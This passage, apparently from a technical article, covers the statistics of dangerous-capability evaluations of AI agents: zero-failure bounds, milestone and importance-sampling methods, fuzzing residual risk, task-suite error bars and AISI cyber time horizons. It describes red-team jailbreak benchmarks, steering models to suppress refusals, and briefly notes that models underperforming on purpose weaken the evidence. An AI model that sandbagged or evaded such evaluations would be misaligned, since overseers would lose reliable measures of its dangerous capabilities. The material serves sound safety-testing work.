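| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% | 95% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

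At the $85 that a run on a cyber range can cost, 299 runs cost about $25,000 and 2,995 cost about $255,000.

An evaluator who hopes to show that the rate is below 1% also needs the true rate to be well below 1%. If it is 0.5%, there is a 78% chance that at least one of 299 runs will succeed. One success raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. A plan that allows for one success needs 473 runs to bring the bound down to 1%, and the evaluator has to choose between this plan and the 299-run plan beforehand.

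If runs are positively correlated, they are more likely to all fail at any given average success rate, so the formula gives an upper bound that is too low. The bound also applies only to the token budget per run that was tested. A thousand failed runs of 10 million tokens each do not limit the same model's success rate at 100 million tokens per run.

### Attackers with several tries

For an attacker with k independent tries, the evaluator can convert the upper bound on p into one on pass@k. At the upper bound, (1 − p)^n is 0.05, so (1 − p)^k is 0.05^(k/n), and the bound on pass@k becomes

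1 − 0.05^(k/n).

When k equals n, this is 95% for any n. So whether we see ten failures or a thousand, we can't exclude a 95% chance that someone who gets the same number of tries will succeed at least once.

If an agent fails ten independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its chance of succeeding at least once in ten more is also 95%. A best guess would be lower. After n straight failures, a Bayesian who started with a uniform prior on the success rate would put the chance of at least one success in the next k runs at k/(n + k + 1). For ten more runs after ten failures, this is 48%, which is still too high to be reassuring.

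To keep the bound on pass@k at or below 5%, the evaluator needs 0.05^(k/n) to be at least 0.95. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n ≥ k · ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4k.

A claim about an attacker with ten tries therefore requires 585 clean runs, and a claim about one with a hundred requires 5,841, which would cost about $500,000 on the same cyber range. Tolerating a 50% chance that the attacker succeeds lowers the number of clean runs needed per try from 58 to about 4.3. If several attackers use the same model, k has to include all their tries, since one success among them may be enough to cause the harm.

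### How far a clean result should move belief

The upper bound takes no account of what the evaluator believed beforehand. Kaur calculates how much a clean result should shift belief between two hypotheses. Under elevated risk, a trial produces harm with probability p. Under acceptable risk, it does so with probability rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For n trials without harm it is

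[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n.

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the new odds. Kaur's trials are red-team benchmark prompts, which are meant to provoke harmful answers, but the formula works equally well for agent runs.

AdvBench, one of these benchmarks, has 520 prompts. Suppose elevated risk means a rate of 1% and acceptable risk means 0.5%. After a clean result, someone who considered the two equally likely should lower the probability of elevated risk from 50% to 7%. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to 44%.

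How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds, the likelihood ratio of elevated risk to lower risk has to fall to 0.01. In Kaur's calculation with r = 0.5, where the lower risk is half the elevated risk, this takes 915 clean trials when elevated risk means 1%, 9,204 when it means 0.1%, and 92,097 when it means 0.01%.

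One harmful result among the n trials is also evidence. It carries the same weight as a clean result when p is about

ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)).

With r = 0.5, this rate is 1.33 in 1,000 for the 520 prompts in AdvBench and about 7% for ten runs of an agent. At lower rates, a single success shifts belief more than failure on every attempt does. If elevated risk means a 0.01% rate of harmful answers, a clean result on AdvBench multiplies the odds of elevated risk by 0.97, while one harmful answer multiplies them by 1.95.

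Above twice the crossing rate, a single harmful result in this comparison is evidence for the safer hypothesis, because elevated risk would probably have produced more than one. That is correct for choosing between two rates, but it shouldn't reassure anyone asking whether an agent can do a dangerous task at all. Kaur treats that question separately and concludes that a reproduced success can nearly settle it, while failures under rare-event conditions provide little evidence about it.

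Kaur also audited eight test suites. A model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of producing no harmful responses in 299 trials, and seven of the suites have at least 299 prompts. Meeting the same standard for a 0.1% harm rate takes 2,995 trials, but the largest suite has 2,100 prompts. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would produce no harmful responses to StrongREJECT's 313 prompts 73% of the time.

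Kaur assumed the harm rates and did not run the suites, so the audit's results come only from the suites' sample sizes. Two of the eight suites don't measure harmful answers. XSTest checks whether a model refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test.

The first of three more important assumptions is the choice of r. Kaur mostly uses 0.5 because safety reports often claim that a risk has been halved, but supporting a claim of "cannot" means comparing a dangerous rate with a rate near zero, which calls for a smaller r. At a dangerous rate of 1%, shifting the odds tenfold takes about 255 clean trials with r = 0.1, compared with 458 with r = 0.5. Clean results are therefore stronger evidence for "cannot" than the headline figures suggest.

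Another assumption is that the runs are independent. Kaur shows that clusters of 25 similar prompts with a correlation of only 0.1 reduce the effective sample to about 29% of its nominal size. Kaur's claim that no feasible benchmark can certify the rarest harms also assumes a ceiling of 100,000 trials. Researchers have sampled far more than 100,000 short chatbot answers, but the ceiling is high for agents, because 100,000 runs at $85 each would cost $8.5 million.

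Kaur's most useful point for agents is that a more discriminating procedure can provide more evidence than a larger sample. Suppose an expert team would get a dangerous result from 90% of models that have the capability and from 10% of models with acceptable risk. One failed campaign by that team divides the odds of elevated risk by nine. A passive benchmark at a rate of 0.1% would need roughly 4,400 prompts with no dangerous result to do the same. If the team would instead get the result from 85% of the acceptable models, even five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than that single failure. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the team tries, because each prompt depends on earlier answers.

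The same reasoning applies to scaffolds. If a capable model succeeds on half its runs with a good scaffold, it would fail ten runs in a row only once in 1,024 evaluations. With a poor scaffold that lowers its success rate to 5%, it would do so about 60% of the time.

These rates are hard to know. Kaur proposes a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. But if the team succeeds with 9 of 10 reference models, the exact interval for its success rate is 55% to nearly 100%. If the rate is 55%, and still 10% for acceptable models, a failed campaign only halves the odds. The control also provides little evidence about a model that is weakly elicited or underperforms on purpose.

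### Partial progress through milestones

A failed run can still show how close the agent came to succeeding. An agent that stopped one step before the end came closer than one that never found the first machine. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) proposed two ways to use this information.

The milestone method divides a task into stages and starts the agent several times at the beginning of each stage, as if it had already completed the earlier ones. The estimated success rate for the whole task is the product of the success rates for the stages. If an agent passes each of four stages in 3 of 10 attempts, the estimate is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. At that rate, forty complete runs would probably produce no successes.

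The method can also make failures look like much stronger evidence that an agent cannot do a task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a task with four milestones on which two Gemini models had each failed all ten attempts at every stage. If a model had failed forty complete runs, its success rate could still be as high as 8.8% at 97.5% confidence. With the forty failures divided evenly among the stages, the highest success rate for a complete run that is still consistent with them comes from a success rate of 8.8% at each stage. The agent has to pass all four stages, so the bound for a complete run is 8.8% to the fourth power, or about 1 in 17,000.

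Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts at individual stages an attacker could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The answer depends on how much progress each failure destroys. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, the forty observed failures support a limit of 169 attempts using a formula, or 185 using a computer-assisted proof. If the attacker keeps every stage already passed, the limit is only 10.

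The formulas show why the numbers are so far apart. Let p be the success rate at each of m stages and B the number of attempts, and suppose success is rare. An attacker who always starts over needs m successes in a row, which has a probability of about B·p^m. An attacker who keeps their progress needs m successes anywhere in the B attempts, which has a probability of about (Bp)^m/m!. For four stages, doubling B roughly doubles the first probability and multiplies the second by about 16.

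An exploit developer working in private can usually save a leaked memory address or a working first stage, so 10 is the more realistic figure for that threat. An intruder whom defenders remove after each mistake is closer to the other case.

Both figures depend on assumptions that can't be checked from the forty failures. The agent must have no other route to the goal, and its success rate from a prepared starting point must be at least as high as from any state it reaches by itself. Multiplying the rates also requires that each stage's prepared-start rate remain an upper limit whatever happened earlier in the run. Suppose that in 5% of campaigns the agent finds a good overall plan and passes every stage, and that otherwise it fails every stage. Two stages tested separately from fresh starts would each have a 5% success rate. Multiplying these rates gives 0.25% for passing both, but the true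 rate is 5%.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the milestone method on ten tasks that were easy enough to measure directly. Most came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and involved running code and solving logic or mathematics problems. They ran each task in full 100 times and attempted each milestone 100 times, mostly with GPT-4o.

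The method worked well when a complete run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. The measured success rate then fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on just one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated the agent. Agents had reached correct answers by routes that the milestones did not include, even though Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks whose steps depend strongly on one another. Hacking tasks usually offer more alternative routes, so the method's error could well be larger on them.

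This bias makes an agent look safer than it is. Breaking a task into stages reduces random error and shows where the agent gets stuck, so it gives good early warning when the agent starts to pass a stage it used to fail. But it should not be used to claim that a complete attack is nearly impossible.

### Help from an expert

The second method, expert best-of-N, is for tasks on which the agent fails even with milestones. At each step the model produces N possible continuations, ranked by the probability it assigns to them, and an expert picks the first that seems likely to make progress. Choosing the continuation ranked i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. Converting the total bits back into a probability gives the estimated success rate, which is the product of 1/(i(i + 1)) over all the steps.

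The formula gives too low an estimate even for an agent that needs no help. Each step contributes a factor of 1/2 even if the first continuation is good, so ten such steps give an estimate of 1 in 1,024, although the agent might have succeeded every time. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were too low on all their tasks and hardly correlated with the measured rates. They consider the method unreliable for safety decisions.

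Expert help can still be useful for discovering what a model might do. But the conversion to a probability is flawed, and statisticians have a better-founded method for it.

### Sampling rare successes more often

Importance sampling estimates a rare event by making it common and then correcting for the change. The evaluator draws outputs from an altered model and weights each one by

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the altered model).

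If the altered model produces the target behaviour in 20% of samples, and those samples are on average 2,000 times less likely under the original model, the original model's estimated rate is 20%/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. This weighted average is unbiased as long as the altered model can produce every output the original can.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this method to measure how often chatbots answer harmful requests. To make refusals less likely, they added a vector to each model's internal activations, and they mixed in the original model to keep the sample weights from varying too much. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

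They also showed that a single answer can be misleading. They first collected one answer to each of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, always choosing the most probable token, and Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

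An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and even a very accurate judge makes mistakes over 10,000 samples. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if all 10,000 answers to each request were harmless. The 74% is therefore less certain than the number of samples suggests, although rates well above the judge's error rate would still be informative.

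Importance sampling is difficult to apply to dangerous capabilities. Removing a refusal makes a model reveal something it already knows, but no simple change makes it good at breaking into networks. An evaluator could instead give the agent hints and correct for how unlikely its actions would have been without them, which would be a sounder version of expert best-of-N. However, the correction multiplies together a probability ratio for every token the agent writes, and over millions of tokens the resulting weights can vary so much that one run dominates the estimate. The evaluator also needs the model's token probabilities, which commercial services often withhold.

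Subset simulation works without those probabilities. Like the milestone method, it multiplies conditional probabilities, but it chooses the intermediate levels from the data. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find prompts that make a model produce extremely long or repetitive answers. It tests a set of random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme answers, generates variations whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

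The method estimated such probabilities for 12 models with as few as 200 evaluations. The probabilities are for artificial prompts built from another language model's vocabulary, and they changed substantially depending on which model supplied it. Eshra and colleagues therefore present them as a way to compare models, not as rates to expect in use.

For an agent, the counterpart would be to save the state of its most advanced runs and continue from each saved state several times. This avoids the fixed route that biases the milestone method, because the agent reached the saved states by itself. This approach needs a score that rises reliably as the agent approaches success, and a cyber range may not have one, since the route that looks most advanced can be a dead end.

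### Forecasting from the largest observed probabilities

Another approach extrapolates from the prompts that came closest to causing harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) assigned each prompt an elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the target behaviour. They could often calculate this from the model's token probabilities, even if the behaviour never appeared in a sample.

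They then took the ten highest probabilities among the tested prompts and transformed each one, q, into −ln(−ln q). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, predicts that under suitable conditions these scores increase linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest probability among many more prompts.

When the method used 900 prompts to forecast misuse across 90,000, its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across a wider range of settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, and much of that probably came from a minority of very large misses. The method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

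These forecasts cover up to a thousand times as many prompts as the evaluation, but Jones and colleagues tested single answers, assumed that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, and did not consider attackers who adapt. A more basic obstacle for agents is that fitting a line requires some probabilities above zero, and ten failed runs of a cyberattack produce only zeros. An evaluator could vary the prompts or scaffolds and run each variant many times, but could extrapolate only from variants that sometimes succeed.

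### Fuzzing campaigns that find nothing

Fuzzing researchers have the same problem when a campaign finds no crash. They use the term *residual risk* for the probability that the next input triggers an undiscovered bug. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) proposed estimating it with methods from ecology. A biologist catching insects in a forest wants to know how likely the next one is to be a new species. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect, and a feature such as the path it takes through the program corresponds to the species.

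The Good–Turing estimate of the chance of finding something new is

number of species seen exactly once / number of samples.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed Good-Turing estimation while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. It uses the number of species seen only once to estimate how many similarly rare ones remain unseen.

Suppose 10,000 random inputs cause no crash and follow 60 different paths through the program, and 12 of those paths are followed only once. The estimated chance that the next input follows a new path is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. Triggering an undiscovered bug would count as something new, so 0.12% is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input triggers one.

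For independent inputs from a fixed source, the rule of three gives a tighter upper limit on the same risk, 0.03% at 95% confidence, because it uses the absence of crashes directly. Good–Turing helps a tester decide whether to continue, because it indicates whether the fuzzer is still finding new behaviour or has nearly exhausted what it can reach.

The Good–Turing estimate can be too high or too low. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an imaginary program in which the hundredth input enters a rarely used region and reaches about a thousand pieces of code for the first time. If each piece counts as a species, the number of species seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 inputs gives an estimate of 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Counting the inputs that contain a species seen only once gives 3 out of 100, or 3%. On real programs,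 the median error of an estimator based on this idea was one-fifth that of Good–Turing.

The opposite error arises when the fuzzer adapts to earlier results. A greybox fuzzer records which code each input reaches and builds new inputs from those that reached new code, so its chance of finding a particular bug can rise during the campaign. Böhme initially found that the standard estimators worked reasonably well for one such fuzzer. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found that these estimators substantially underestimate the risk, and that a tester who relies on them may need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

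Bounds from independent agent runs may also be too low for attackers who learn from their failures. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also limits its estimate to attackers with similar or fewer resources and a similarly or less efficient fuzzer. A clean evaluation of an agent likewise covers only attackers whose scaffold, budget and skill are no better than the evaluator's.

The Good–Turing estimate is of little use with ten agent runs. If the evaluator classifies runs by their full sequence of commands, all ten will differ, and the estimated chance that the next run will differ from all of them is 100%. If the evaluator classifies them by the last step completed, and seven stop at step 6, two at step 9 and one at step 14, the estimated chance of a new stopping point is 10%. The estimate depends on the classification, and reaching a new step is still far from completing the attack.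 The estimate becomes more useful when an evaluator can afford thousands of runs.

The growing difficulty of finding new bugs might seem reassuring. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed campaigns on almost 300 programs and found that each additional bug within a fixed time requires multiplying the number of machines. In their hypothetical example, a company finds nothing with 25,000 machines, then finds and fixes five critical bugs with 2.5 million. An attacker would then need 250 million machines to find up to five more in the same time.

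This pattern applies to the number of *different* bugs that a campaign finds, because it finds the easy ones first and the rest are increasingly rare. Similarly, the number of tasks an agent solves grows slowly as its budget rises. Finding one particular bug takes much less computation, and Böhme and Falk found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find it again. Running an agent repeatedly on one dangerous task is like searching for one particular bug. If the agent's success rate is 1 in 100,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 runs instead of 10 raises the chance of success almost a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%.

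## Combining results from many tasks

Evaluators usually test an agent on a task suite, a set of tasks that covers some area of skill, and report its average success rate. AISI, for example, has a suite of 96 narrow cyber tasks, which are self-contained challenges in skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering. The uncertainty in the average depends on whether the claim covers only the tasks in the suite or all tasks of the same kind.

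### These tasks or all tasks of this kind

If an evaluator claims that an agent solves 60% of the tasks in a particular suite, only luck in the runs can make the observed average wrong, and enough runs will remove that error. If the evaluator claims that the agent solves 60% of web vulnerabilities in general, the suite is only a sample of them. Another sample would have given a different average, no matter how many times each task was run.

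A score can be a correct measurement of performance on a benchmark's tasks and still be nearly useless for predicting performance on other tasks. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks and keystrokes of a leading model's successful runs on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks that always start from the same state. They then wrote a script of about one megabyte that repeats those actions without looking at the screen. The script solved 71.1% of the tasks, and the model itself solved 70.6%. On DigiWorld, their own benchmark of 15 simulated phone apps, the data, appearance and starting screen change between runs. The model solved 45.7% of the tasks there, and the script solved 6.9%.

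Safety claims mostly concern the wider population of tasks, because attackers choose targets that are not in the suite. To calculate a standard error for such a claim, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) asks evaluators to assume that the questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population. The assumption is convenient but rarely true of dangerous-capability suites, whose designers tend to choose tasks they can build cheaply and grade automatically. The standard error then accounts for chance variation in which tasks were drawn, but not for bias from the designers' preferences.

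An evaluator can also generalise to some kinds of new task but not others. D'Oro and colleagues treat their 15 apps as fixed and the tasks within each app as a sample, so their intervals apply to new tasks in the same apps but not to tasks in other apps.

### Two sources of error in an average

Suppose a suite has N tasks and the agent makes m independent runs at each. If the tasks are a random sample, the variance of the average success rate is

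B/N + W/(N · m).

B is the variance of true success rates between tasks. W is the variance of a single run's result within a task, averaged over the tasks. For a task with success rate p, that variance is p(1 − p). The standard error is the square root of the sum. For a claim about these tasks only, the sum omits B/N.

Take a population in which the agent has a 10% success rate on half the tasks and 90% on the other half. The average is 50%, B is 0.16 and W is 0.09. Different ways of spending the runs give these standard errors, in percentage points:

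| Design | Total runs | Claim about all such tasks | Claim about these tasks only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 tasks, 1 run each | 200 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 20 tasks, 1 run each | 20 | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| 20 tasks, 10 runs each | 200 | 9.2 | 2.1 |
| 20 tasks, 100 runs each | 2,000 | 9.0 | 0.7 |

With 20 tasks, increasing the runs from 20 to 2,000 barely improves the estimate for all such tasks, because the error comes mainly from having only 20 tasks. A common mistake is to pool the 200 results from the third design and treat them as 200 coin tosses, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points. That is too small for a claim about all such tasks and too large for a claim about these 20.

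Both errors are easy to estimate from data. For the wider claim, the evaluator calculates each task's observed success rate, takes the standard deviation of those N rates and divides it by √N. The result already includes the luck of the runs. For the suite alone, if task i has observed rate rᵢ, the standard error is

√(Σ rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)/(m − 1)) / N.

Separating variation between tasks from luck requires at least two runs per task. With only one run each, the coin-toss formula still gives an upper limit on the error for the suite alone.

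*AgentHPOBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents tune the settings of machine-learning systems, ran some of its agents only once and calculated intervals by resampling the tasks. It warns that these intervals reflect only the choice of tasks and not the uncertainty across repeated runs. This slightly understates what the intervals cover, since each result is partly due to chance in that run, and the spread between tasks therefore includes both sources of variation. But the warning is partly right, because the intervals cannot show how far a second pass over the same tasks would move the score, and they miss anything that shifts a whole pass at once, such as an overloaded server.

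### More tasks or more runs

If an evaluator can do T runs, the second part of the variance is W/T however they divide the runs among tasks. The first part, B/N, is smallest when N is as large as possible, so the best way to estimate the average is to run T different tasks once each. Birattari reached this result for stochastic optimizers in 2004. Campelo and Wanner (2020) agree, but point out that the result concerns only the accuracy of the average, and that one run per problem gives very little information about how an algorithm behaves on any particular problem.

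The result also assumes that a new task costs no more than another run of an old one. This is often true for optimizers, because a computer can generate test problems by the thousand. It is false for realistic hacking tasks, which experts have to build and check. If a task costs a to build and b to run, the most accurate average for a given sum of money comes from about

m = √(a · W / (b · B))

runs per task. With the variances above, a task that costs $5,000 to build and $10 to run deserves about 17 runs.

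Dangerous-capability work also needs repeated runs because its claims often concern individual tasks. If an agent fails a task once, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate for that task is still 95%, so one run on each of 200 tasks shows very little about any one of them. One run per task also isn't enough to estimate pass@k, which depends on each task's success rate.

A sensible plan is therefore to run most of the tasks a few times each to estimate the average, and to spend the rest of the money on many runs of the tasks closest to the feared harm.

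### Related tasks and the size of a suite

Miller's article is the usual starting point for error bars on language model benchmarks. One of its main recommendations deals with questions that belong together, such as several questions about the same passage of text. A model that misreads the passage will probably get all of them wrong, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones. The remedy is a clustered standard error, whose square is

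SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. When the scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

The correction for clustering can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary one. The 9,622 questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On a set of 250 mathematics problems, each translated into ten languages, clustering nearly doubled the standard error. A cyber suite with five challenges built on the same web framework needs the same correction. Repeated runs of one task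 also form a group, so the evaluator should average them before calculating the suite's standard error.

Miller recommends repeating each question until W/m is small compared with B, because further repeats then barely reduce the variance. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, four runs per question halve the variance of a single pass, and more runs can never reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. At a temperature of 0, a model that answered a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time would always get it right, and one that it answered correctly 40% of the time would always be wrong. With evenly spread rates, this triples B from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs cannot reduce B.

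The same formula helps with planning. To estimate the average over all such tasks to within plus or minus h, the evaluator needs about

N = 1.96² · (B + W/m) / h²

tasks. In the example with rates of 10% and 90%, a margin of 10 points takes 97 tasks with one run each or 65 tasks with ten runs each. The second plan saves 32 tasks at the price of 553 extra runs.

Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a benchmark needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap between two models, and suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. All suites of realistic attacks are much smaller. With 96 tasks, the smallest gap detectable under the same assumptions is about 9.5 points. Bowyer and colleagues showed that the normal approximation behind these calculations also becomes unreliable for suites this small, so the numbers are better for planning an evaluation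 than for reporting its results.

### Resampling tasks and runs together

Much of the work since Miller's article deals with data in several layers, where runs belong to tasks and tasks belong to apps or types of attack. In the hierarchical bootstrap, a popular method for such data, the evaluator draws N tasks at random from the suite, with replacement, and then draws m runs from each drawn task's recorded runs. They calculate the average, repeat the procedure a thousand times or more, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

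D'Oro and colleagues tested versions of this method in simulations based on their DigiWorld results. When they resampled only the runs, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the apps' data, appearance and starting screens as well raised this to 56%, and also resampling the tasks raised it to 95%.

D'Oro and colleagues conclude that every level of resampling is necessary, but they added the levels one at a time and resampled tasks last, so their simulation does not show whether resampling tasks alone would have been enough. In a simple suite it is enough, because each drawn task comes with its recorded runs, which already reflect the random variation between runs. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) resamples only tasks, on the grounds that attempts at one task share its goal, tools and environment.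 Resampling the runs too counts some of the variation between runs twice, but this does little harm. With 20 tasks and ten runs each, it raises the standard error in the example from 9.2 to about 9.4 points.

The order of the draws matters more. *GraSP* (2026), which compares methods for organising an agent's skills, draws three complete passes through the benchmark and then draws tasks within each pass. If each pass gets a different draw of tasks, an easy draw in one pass can offset a hard draw in another. That could not happen in the experiment, where every pass used the same tasks. In the 20-task example, this order would give a standard error of about 4 points for the wider claim, but the correct figure is 9.2. The evaluator should draw the tasks once and use them for every pass.

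Hierarchical Bayesian models assume that the success rates of the tasks come from a common distribution, and estimate that distribution and the individual rates together. Their advantage is that they use results from other tasks to inform the estimate for a task with few runs. If an agent fails a task in all three runs, the model estimates a small success rate instead of zero, and that rate depends on how the agent did on the other tasks. AISI published HiBayES, a framework for such models, in May 2025.

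In safety work, this borrowing can hide a dangerous ability. Suppose the rest of a suite suggests an average success rate of 2%, and the statistical model gives this as much weight as 25 runs. If the agent then solves one task in 3 of 10 runs, the estimate for that task is (0.5 + 3)/(25 + 10), or 10%, a third of the observed rate. This is reasonable if the task is like the others and the agent was lucky, but too low if the agent is unusually good at this kind of attack. The evaluator should publish the raw 3 of 10 next to the estimate.

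Another AISI tool from 2026, optstop, allocates runs during an evaluation. It continues where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This can save a lot of money, as long as the measure of precision works for extreme results. A normal-approximation interval, for instance, has zero width after two failures in two runs, so the evaluator would stop running the hard tasks first.

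### AISI's cyber time horizons

AISI also uses its narrow suite to estimate a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In May 2026, AISI explained that it had timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Each model gets up to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble those in the suite.

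To get such a number, an evaluator fits a curve to the success rates. The usual choice is a logistic curve, in which the probability of solving a task of length t is

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b · ln t))).

The parameter a represents the model's capability, and b represents how quickly its performance declines as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% and solving for the task length t gives a horizon of e^((a − ln 4)/b). AISI calculates its error bars from 1,000 hierarchical resamples of tasks and runs, so they account for both random variation between runs and the choice of tasks.

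The curve is least well supported for long tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. But repeated attempts don't increase the number of tasks in the sample. If these six are treated as a random sample of long cyber tasks, solving all six supports only the claim that the model can solve at least 54% of such tasks, which is the lower bound of the exact 95% confidence interval.

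For models this strong, the upper ends of AISI's error bars become very large because of the resampling. When an evaluator draws N tasks with replacement from a suite of N, any particular task is missing from about 37% of resamples. A model that fails only one long task will appear to solve every long task in those resamples. They contain no long-task failures to lower the fitted curve, so the estimated horizon can be far beyond the longest task in the suite. The lower ends remain informative because they depend on tasks the model has solved.

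In February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025 it had estimated 8 months. Leaving out any single model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend does not depend on any one model. It could still depend on the tasks, since all the models attempted the same ones. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above the trend.

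AISI's July results show that the horizon depends heavily on the token budget. AISI estimated the best models' horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. The 14-hour estimate calls for caution because the longest task in the suite took 12 hours in May. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate extrapolates beyond the data.

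Other task suites give different doubling times. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by the firm Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The study estimated that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could solve three-hour tasks half the time with 2 million tokens. According to AISI, data from METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering. These studies differ in their tasks, and some also differ in their budgets or required success rates, so the gap between 4.2 and 5.7 months doesn't mean that any of them made a mistake. The gap is a better guide to the uncertainty than any one study's error bar, and all the studies found that the horizon doubles within about half a year.

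### When models solve nearly everything

A suite is saturated when the best models succeed almost every time. Its average can hardly rise, so it no longer shows how much better the next model is. METR (2026) notes that many benchmarks based on human abilities stop being useful as models become very good.

AISI's token limit postpones this. Without the limit, success rates are so high that the time horizon can't be calculated. The limit keeps the suite usable for comparing models over time, but the resulting time horizon only describes what a model can do with a small token budget. AISI says it understates what models can do with more tokens, and an attacker has no reason to stay within the limit.

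The other remedy is to use harder tasks, but these can go out of date within months. AISI built Zero Energy after Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in April 2026, and by December it had found two models that solved Zero Energy in every completed run. A range like this still separates models that can solve it from those that cannot, but it can rank the two that always succeed only by cost or speed. Thesis9 reports that the quickest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

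### When one task matters more than the average

An average weights each kind of task by how many the designers happened to include. For its comparison of open and closed models, AISI used 70 of its narrow tasks, with five runs each. Eighteen were for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 were at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level and 8 at expert level. If a new model went from never solving one expert task to always solving it, the average would rise by 1.4 points. Random variation between runs could alone give the average a standard error as high as 2.7 points, so a reader who saw only the average would not notice the improvement.

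Zero Energy is the clearest case. As a 97th task in the narrow suite, it would have made up only about 1% of a model's average. Reported separately, it led the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, to publish *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Constantin reports that the NCSC advises organisations to reassess their resilience now. The models ran with their safeguards disabled, which limits what the result implies about public use, but a defender still learns more from it than from a small change in an average.

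AISI treats its ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow suite when it estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones, because there are so few ranges. That is right for measuring a lag, which is a general trend, but a completed range is stronger evidence that an agent can carry out a whole attack than any number of separate puzzles.

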